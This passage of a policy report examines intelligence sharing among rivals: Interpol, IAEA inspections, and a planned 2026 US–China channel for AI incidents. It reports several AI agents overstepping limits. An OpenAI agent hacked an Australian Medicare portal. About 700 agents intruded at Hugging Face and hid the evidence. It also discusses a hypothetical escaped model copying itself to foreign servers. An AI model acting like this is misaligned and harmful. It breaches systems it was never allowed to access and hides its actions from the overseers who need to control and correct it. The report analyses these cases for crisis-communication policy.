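Interpol has also limited its oversight of direct messages from every country. Under a rule it adopted in November 2024, headquarters may not read a message on which it wasn't copied unless it has permission or learns of a possible violation. According to an article Magri co-wrote for EJIL: Talk!, a change in November 2025 restricted the commission in a similar way. Bureaus send tens of millions of messages a year, so a government whose Red Notice fails can ask for the same person's location with little risk that Interpol will detect it.

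A reasonable argument for this privacy is that police may write more openly if officials from other countries working in Lyon can't read their messages. But the person whose address a bureau requests usually won't learn of the message and so can't complain about it.

### Whether to suspend the worst offenders

Amnesty International USA wants Interpol to suspend states that misuse its system. A milder proposal, made by Magri, Bromund and Grossman in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* (2026), is a public register of countries under special controls, which Interpol calls corrective measures. These range from closer checks to a partial or full suspension of a bureau's right to request notices. Interpol seldom names the countries concerned, but a leaked memo listed six in April 2025, including Russia, Belarus and Syria.

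Interpol replies that its constitution has no provision for suspending or expelling a member, and that corrective measures are meant to improve behaviour, not punish it. A spokesperson told Tatlow that secrecy encourages the country to cooperate and avoids politicising the process. In one case that an Interpol official described in 2025, 30–40% of a country's notices had broken the rules over six months, and many targeted activists and critics. Two years of quiet supervision reportedly brought that share down to zero.

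That is the best evidence for Interpol's approach, but Interpol did not name the country, so outsiders can't check whether the abuse ended or moved into direct messages. Magri and colleagues also object that supervision assumes countries break the rules by mistake. Supervision can teach a careless bureau to fill in forms properly, but it won't dissuade a government that is deliberately pursuing its critics.

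Police value the channel because criminals also flee to countries with bad governments. Disclose, though critical of Interpol, credits it with making possible the arrests of Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic, later convicted over the Srebrenica genocide. In 2025, border checks in 20 countries around the Mediterranean identified 328 people subject to notices or diffusions, 57 of them with suspected links to terrorism, according to World Border Congress' *INTERPOL border security operation yields record arrests, vital information on terrorist travel*. Interpol (2026) reports 21 arrests from a hunt for high-priority fugitives involving investigators from 57 countries.

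These figures come from Interpol and do not show how many of the suspects police would have found anyway. But cooperation seems to survive very bad relations. In a July 2026 interview in Falaleev's *Politseiskaya diplomatiya* (2026), Yuri Zhdanov, a Russian legal official, said cooperation was continuing even with countries that support Ukraine.

Interpol's former chief lawyer, Joël Sollier, told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, "I would love to have only requests from Switzerland". Interpol would be easier to trust if it accepted requests only from countries with good courts, but it would be much less useful for finding a murderer who had fled a country with bad courts.

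Checking an abusive bureau's diffusions before they go out is therefore a better remedy than a full suspension, provided that Interpol also checks the bureau's messages. Legitimate requests would be slower but would still go through. The weakness is staffing, since the task force and the commission already struggle with their workload.

The filter can also remove notices that should stay in place. Disclose reports that a corrupt network in Moldova, involving a former head of the commission, got Red Notices removed for at least 28 alleged criminals.

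At its December 2026 meeting in Hong Kong, Interpol's General Assembly adopted revised quality standards for national bureaus and made the Silver Notice permanent, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). The notice helps police trace criminal assets. Ben Keith, a lawyer quoted by Tatlow, welcomes it as a crime-fighting tool but warns that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice. A dissident could lose access to a bank account for months while trying to get a Silver Notice removed.

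### Giving secrets to nuclear inspectors

Interpol mostly passes on what its members send, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can itself investigate secret intelligence from a member. The IAEA is the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and the agency began to use more intelligence from its members. A state might give the agency a satellite image of a suspicious building. The agency can then compare the image with its own records, ask the accused government for an explanation and request a visit. If inspectors find traces of uranium, the agency can report them without revealing which state sent it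 there or how that state knew. The inspection gives the finding a second, public source, much as a reconnaissance flight did for Allied decrypts in 1943.

North Korea was an early test of intelligence sharing with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and the agency's board saw them in a closed session in February 1993. The images persuaded the board, but North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

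The agency has also caught false intelligence. In early 2003 Washington gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, and on 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. In February, other UN inspectors had checked Curveball's story by searching a site he had described as a mobile germ-weapons facility. A wall stood where he had said trucks drove through, and the inspectors found no trace of biological agents. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq despite these findings.

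### Does a trusted recipient make states share more?

A state that discovers a violation often wants to reveal it but fears exposing its sources and methods. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can keep secrets, because it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without showing it to everyone.

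Suppose a state values exposing a violation at 5 and keeping its source at 10. If publishing the evidence has an 80% chance of giving the source away, the expected loss is 8 and the state keeps quiet. If giving the evidence to the agency instead lowers that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 2 and the state should share it, as long as the agency can still expose the violation.

Carnegie and Carson tested this with data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

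The cause is hard to isolate because the agency's reforms followed both the shock of Iraq's secret programme and the end of the Cold War, and either could have led to more sharing or fewer weapons programmes. States still withhold intelligence when they prefer to act alone. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the agency on it until April 2008, and ElBaradei complained about the delay. Inspectors later found uranium particles at the site, but Syria had already cleared away the ruins.

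The argument is most convincing about the sender's fear of exposure and less developed on whether the accused state will trust the result. Carnegie and Carson accept that informed states gain subtle influence over the organisation. Few countries have the satellites and spies to find a hidden nuclear site, and those that do look hardest at their adversaries. Inspectors can tell whether a tip is true, but true tips can still direct nearly all their attention at one side's enemies.

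Rivals also have a precedent for suspecting that other members will use an international body for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used UNSCOM, a UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, to help it eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and press reports in January 1999 showed that the accusation was at least partly right. The UN replaced UNSCOM that December.

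Iran makes a similar accusation against the IAEA. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel shared material from it with the agency. Israel also publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples taken there the following year, so the agency did not have to rely on Israel's claims about the site. In June 2025, a day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it within three weeks.

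## The US–China channel for AI incidents

No international agency inspects AI developers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. If an American or Chinese AI system got out of control and threatened the other country, the two governments would have to alert each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for this, but the public commitment is one sentence long and leaves out most of what the channel's users would need to know.

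### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to value them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier talks on climate change.

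The two governments did not hold a second round of talks, but Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University says trade negotiators took charge this time because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first session on AI during trade talks in the United States that September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel, Berkowitz (2026) reports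 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, connects the agreement to a mistake that CNN had reported two days before that session. In the spring, during the US–Iran conflict, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu's only evidence for the connection is the order of the dates, and the two presidents had agreed to hold AI talks months before CNN's report.

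### Two versions of the agreement

Each government published its own summary of the September summit. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua.

| | White House | China |
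|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
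| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House says that both leaders agreed to use it. The difference may be only branding. But if American officials came to use "SI" only for the most advanced models, Beijing would count it as an incident when a simple targeting program mistook a fishing boat for a warship, but Washington would not.

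The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident involving a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know which line to use.

At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new arrangement reflected the American approach, which focuses on security and warnings, more than China's broader, more multilateral one. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Guo also described talks with Washington as part of building a stable relationship, Xinhua reported.

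### What happened in November

Sputnik reported that on 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. The channel was evidently not yet working. Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

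Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but also vaguer, because a human who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would count as involved. The article does not mention the incident channel.

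It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin described it as set for that month. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the meeting between Trump and Xi, in which case the Shenzhen meeting may have counted as the dialogue. Neither government is known to have tested or used the channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

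### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct line, with an annex that specified the circuits, the equipment and the languages.

The Washington–Moscow hotline carried typed messages, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate accurately and think before replying. The operators used a commercially available cipher machine, so neither side had to reveal how it protected its secrets. They also exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would have found a fault long before a crisis.

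President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow repeatedly during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, he told Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose without the message.

The 1963 memorandum left each side to decide when to use the line. The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory in the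 other's direction.

The agreement also required the side whose weapon was involved to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side had to act in ways the other was less likely to misinterpret, and either could ask the other for information. The September 2026 texts contain no comparable provisions.

### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. These hotlines have a poor record in emergencies. In April 2001, before the military hotline existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and Chinese officials did not return American calls for hours. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

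In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, but China refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

The problem with the US–China crisis line in 2023 was not technical. Some Chinese strategists think a reliable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese officers may also lack permission to speak until the leadership has settled on a position.

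The seat-belt argument is weaker for AI accidents, because silence from Beijing would do little to keep an American company from losing control of a model. The need to wait for China's leadership is a bigger worry, since an AI agent copying itself between servers could do a lot of damage in the meantime. China's habit of treating communication as a sign of good relations is also dangerous, because an unexplained cyberattack is most likely to be mistaken for a deliberate one when relations are bad.

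### Who answers, and about what

Nobody has publicly said who will staff the channel. Bessent speaks for the American side, but the Treasury does not normally investigate out-of-control software. Huxiu reports that no Chinese agency has clearly taken responsibility for the channel. In Syria, both militaries had assigned officers to staff their line, but people still died because the right person was away from the phone for 27 minutes.

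Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis starts. Weekly tests would be an easy way to begin. Duty officers could send each other a made-up incident and time the reply, which would show whether anyone was there and could reach an AI expert.

The threshold for sending a warning is harder to settle. Huxiu cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. Reporting all of them would mean about ten notices a day, and a serious one would be easy to miss. If each side decided for itself what was serious, it could leave out anything embarrassing.

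According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. LaRoche warns that one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Following the 1971 agreement, the United States and China could define incidents by the danger they create. They could agree to report any AI system that is active on the other country's networks and that its operators cannot stop, along with any failure that the other side might reasonably take for an attack. Most of the 306 cases would probably fall below this threshold. So would the mistake about the cargo ship, because nobody realised that the chatbot was wrong until the operation was under way. A right to ask questions, as in the 1971 agreement, might have helped more, although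 asking about the cargo would have revealed to China that Washington suspected the ship.

Yuyuan Tantian's commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out a more detailed Chinese wish list. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary adds that someone involved in the Chinese negotiations said these details had to wait until November because time was short in September.

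A deadline for governments won't help if they learn of an incident late themselves. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The government of Australia, a close American ally, did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A warning to China would also depend first on a company recognising what its model has done and telling someone.

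The recipient's best response is just as unclear. If an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could warn Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and list the addresses the agent was using. China could block those addresses, but it would also have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government caught hacking might say the same thing. The two governments could agree in advance that the sender would immediately cut off the agent's computing power and let the recipient see the effect. This would work only if the company still controlled the computers running the agent.

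### Information that is safe to exchange

A warning can be useful without explaining how a model works. The table ranks the kinds of technical information roughly by how much they could give away.

| Information | How it would help the recipient | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and a severity scale | Judging how urgent a notice is | Almost nothing |
| Addresses, accounts and file signatures that an escaped agent is using | Finding and blocking it | What the sender's monitoring can detect |
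| Methods for containing and stopping agents | Preventing similar accidents | How developers secure their systems |
| Safety tests | Checking its own models | Dangerous knowledge, if the tests concern biological weapons |
| One model's full test results | Predicting what that model may do | Its strengths and weaknesses |
| Training methods and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | Studying or copying the model | The capability itself |

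The first two rows would probably be enough for most emergency notices. The middle rows suit the slower dialogue, where experts have time to remove sensitive details. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that each side share approaches and tools for a short list of narrow risks that experts can treat as technical problems. It would postpone limits on model releases until the two sides had built some trust. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

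In the 1960s American officials spoke openly about electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and officials could share the idea without handing over any designs. A reliable way to shut down an AI agent might also be worth sharing with a rival, unless the rival could use it to shut down agents that the country sharing it wanted to keep running.

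Safety tests are harder to share than the table suggests, even when they contain nothing dangerous. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test without making it safer. The two countries may therefore do better to exchange descriptions of how they test, with a few examples, and keep most of the questions secret.

Chinese experts have also focused on narrow subjects. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy singles out AI-enabled cyber incidents, which either side could mistake for deliberate escalation, and the misuse of AI in biology. Other Chinese proposals include joint or parallel exercises on AI accidents. In a parallel exercise, each government would work through the same invented incident at home and the two would compare only their decisions, so neither would have to show the other its computers or real models. Abiri suggests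 that the next round of talks cover what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to Bessent's stated aim.

### Distillation, chips and suspicion

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Huxiu reports that China responded but still attended the talks. The dispute gives American officials a reason to keep notices short, because a competitor could train a model on a full record of what an escaped model wrote and did.

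The two governments have tried to keep their dispute over chips out of the talks, as Brookings recommends. The Fudan analysis predicted that AI discussions run by trade negotiators would turn towards export controls, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the September agenda. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, yet Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI three days later. That is mildly encouraging, although it is much easier for either side to agree to a general statement about human control than to admit that it has lost control of a model.

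Each government also doubts the other's intentions. Bessent says keeping an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, China's Foreign Ministry warned against "closed" and exclusive groups, according to Yicai. Huxiu adds that the two sides disagree over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, and that China does not want Washington to decide this alone.

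Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. A side that asks "is this agent yours?" reveals which intrusion it has noticed. If the recipient is responsible, it learns that it has been caught and can change its methods. A notice about a real accident also reveals a weakness before the sender has had time to fix it.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the summit's emphasis on regular contacts between officials as an attempt to make relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Putting trade negotiators in charge of AI works against this, because the channel could then fail along with a tariff deal, much as China suspended drug cooperation over Taiwan in 2022. The channel would be easier to keep staffed during a trade war if its duty officers answered to a permanent technical agency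 in each country.

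## Would a rogue AI make rivals share intelligence?

A weak incident channel would matter less if a rogue AI frightened Washington and Beijing into sharing what they knew. Ronald Reagan raised a similar idea with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. He asked whether Moscow would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev later recalled saying it would, and Reagan promised the same in return.

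The promise was easy to make, because both countries would recognise invaders from space as the enemy and neither would have built them. A rogue AI would probably come from a company in one of the two countries, and its actions might at first look like one government attacking the other.

### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to understand how dangerous it would be to lose control of advanced AI. The Chinese Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects the party worries less about Chinese developers, which it believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors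 and investors.

Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, made the argument in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with two researchers from other organisations. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Kelly also presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI is slipping out of control, based on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack.

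Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, writes in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers", but expects distrust and the difficulty of verification to limit what they can do (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, compares the hope of cooperation to science-fiction films in which humanity unites against extinction, and is only cautiously optimistic that the same will happen in reality.

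Doubters point out that each government sees the other as the problem. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the presidents could still help by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay calling for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its chip purchases. China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

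Much of this disagreement is about pauses and formal agreements, which would require each side to give something up before a disaster. Warning a rival about an escaped model would require giving up much less, so someone could think a treaty is hopeless and still expect the United States to warn China.

### What the two sides would have in common

The simplest reason to expect cooperation is that a rogue AI could harm both the United States and China. Even an attack that hit only China would hurt the United States. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID-19 pandemic.

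But the pandemic is also good evidence that shared harm isn't enough. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before scientists published it on 11 January 2020. By March a Chinese spokesman was suggesting that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The genome was extremely useful, because laboratories anywhere could use it to design tests and compare it with samples from their own patients. So the common threat did produce some valuable sharing, but it came late and was mostly between scientists.

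A second reason is that no state would start out wanting to protect an escaped AI agent, though Washington or Beijing might change its mind if the agent offered it stolen secrets. By contrast, American and Russian officials had trouble sharing intelligence after 2001 partly because they disagreed about which Chechens were terrorists.

Rivals would still have to agree that the AI was out of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as converging on four extreme AI risks, including loss of control, but calls loss of control "the most debated" of the four. If Chinese officials thought that an American AI agent was following orders, they would see its actions as an enemy operation, even if the Americans saw a common threat.

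The third and stronger reason is that the recipient can check some of the evidence without knowing how the sender got it. If Washington gives Beijing the address of a server in China, Chinese police can inspect the server. Washington could also send a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Chinese companies could therefore search for copies of an American model without receiving the model.

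Changing a single character in a file gives it a completely different hash, so an agent that altered its own files would escape the search. A match also proves only that a copy is there, not that it escaped by accident.

### What war games and experiments suggest

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might react to an attack when they don't know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which 50 people played senior US national security officials. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

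In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

If a rogue AI was responsible for the attack, the players wanted to cooperate quickly with China so that both countries could lock down their networks. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They saw that they could hardly do both. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

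This supports the common-threat argument, but only once people know what the threat is. In the game, confirmation took a week, and by then the agents had begun taking over factories. A real president might already have mobilised against China. The exercises also tested only the American side, so they don't show whether China would have accepted the offer or how much intelligence either side would have shared.

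A mistake could escalate much faster than that. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes another RAND scenario, in which an AI misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. China responds quickly, and both sides mobilise more AI-directed systems.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. They discussed whether to keep threat intelligence among trusted partners or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, and had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. A rogue AI would probably make both problems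 worse.

Players behave very differently when they are competing to build the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. How leaders respond to an advanced AI therefore depends greatly on whether they see it as something to contain or to win.

An older experiment suggests that one shared emergency may not be enough to end hostility between rivals. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and had them compete until they raided each other's cabins. The researchers then gave the groups problems to solve together, beginning with a fault in the water supply. The boys cooperated on the water but soon went back to insulting each other, and the hostility faded only after several more joint tasks.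 Governments facing a rogue AI may not get several chances to cooperate, and unlike the boys, they may suspect each other of having created the problem.

### How long the Medicare breach stayed secret

The country where a rogue AI originated would have reason to hide its failure. Recent incidents show that such news can be slow to reach even friendly countries. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November.

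OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The table uses Australian dates.

| Stage | End date | Days taken |
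|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach of 19 June | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 9 |

More than half of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew about the breach. After its agents intruded at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and found the Australian breach. If the Hugging Face intrusion had gone unnoticed, the breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

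According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australians a detailed account, but later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

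Services Australia was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing. A named duty officer would have prevented much of this delay, but not the weeks that passed before OpenAI wrote.

OpenAI had no strategic rivalry with Australia to make it hesitate. An American company would have more reasons to delay a warning to China, including its lawyers' worries about revealing technology. But the Medicare breach did little damage, and companies may move faster when people are in danger. OpenAI seems to have moved faster over the Hugging Face incident, which Bot Mutiny dates to July. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a public statement by OpenAI on 21 July.

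A developer also can't report what its agents have hidden from it. Khalid (2026) writes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion and then hid the evidence.

Khalid notes that no Chinese model or laboratory was involved. This is weak evidence that Chinese models are better controlled, because Chinese developers may disclose less. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the AI safety organisation Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year.

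### Why an honest government might still wait

A government can have sensible reasons to keep quiet about an AI's escape. Suppose telling China would do Washington 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while staying silent would do 50 if the agent then spread. On the first day, Washington's experts are 90% sure they can contain the agent quietly. The expected harm from silence is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so Washington says nothing. A week later, the experts are only 50% sure. The expected harm from silence is now 25, so Washington warns China.

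The warning therefore comes when containment is already failing and China has lost a week of preparation. If admitting an escape did Washington 4 units of harm instead of 10, it would send the warning on the first day. The two governments might reduce that harm by promising, for example, not to impose sanctions over an accident that the other side reported promptly. Aviation authorities use a similar idea to get pilots to report their own mistakes.

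One drawback of a useful warning is that it reveals what the model can do. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia how its model had made the server carry out instructions. Australia could use this information to fix the fault, but a rival could use it to attack anyone who had not fixed theirs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if a US-led project stops training a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Washington should tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities. Good evidence would also show China how far ahead the Americans were.

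Methods of controlling AI are safer to share, for the same reason that electronic locks for nuclear weapons were. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some of these methods even if China shared nothing in return. Some incident reports are less safe to share, because the details of a successful break-in help attackers as well as defenders.

A rogue AI may also harm some countries more than others. China could stop helping the United States with fentanyl in 2022 with little harm to itself because the drug was mostly killing Americans. If an escaped agent disrupted American power stations and left Chinese ones alone, some officials in Beijing might be content to wait before helping, particularly if they expected the damage to stay in America. They would be taking a risk, because an agent that can copy itself may spread to China too.

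Finally, one side may hope to capture the system. GCSP quotes Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". A government that believes this would find it hard to delete a rival's best model if a copy turned up on one of its servers. The United States and the Soviet Union were still allies in 1945 when they competed to seize Germany's rocket engineers and V-2 missile parts.

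### A hypothetical escape

In a hypothetical case, a model that an American company is testing escapes and copies itself to rented servers in Virginia and in Guizhou, a province in south-western China. If its files take up one terabyte and the connection carries ten gigabits a second, each copy takes about 13 minutes. The model hasn't attacked anything yet.

| Time since escape | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows | What each needs from the other | What could carry it |
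|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Nothing, though the company has noticed a large transfer | Nothing | Washington needs the Guizhou server cut off; Beijing needs to know that it has a problem | A call between companies' security teams |
| One day | The company's account and some server addresses | That someone is breaking into Chinese computers from American addresses | Washington needs the copies shut down; Beijing needs to know whether this is an attack and where else to look | A one-way warning, then a deconfliction line |
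| One week | That altered copies are running in other countries | Much the same, and perhaps how the model works | Recent sightings, and assurances about captured copies | Exchange against a common enemy, and police channels |

After one hour, a line between the governments is useless because neither has anything to report. The company's engineers could call the Chinese hosting firm, but they may not know whom to call or whether they are allowed to. Before the September talks, Washington proposed asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate, and for most purposes it probably is, but in the first hour only the companies have the relevant information.

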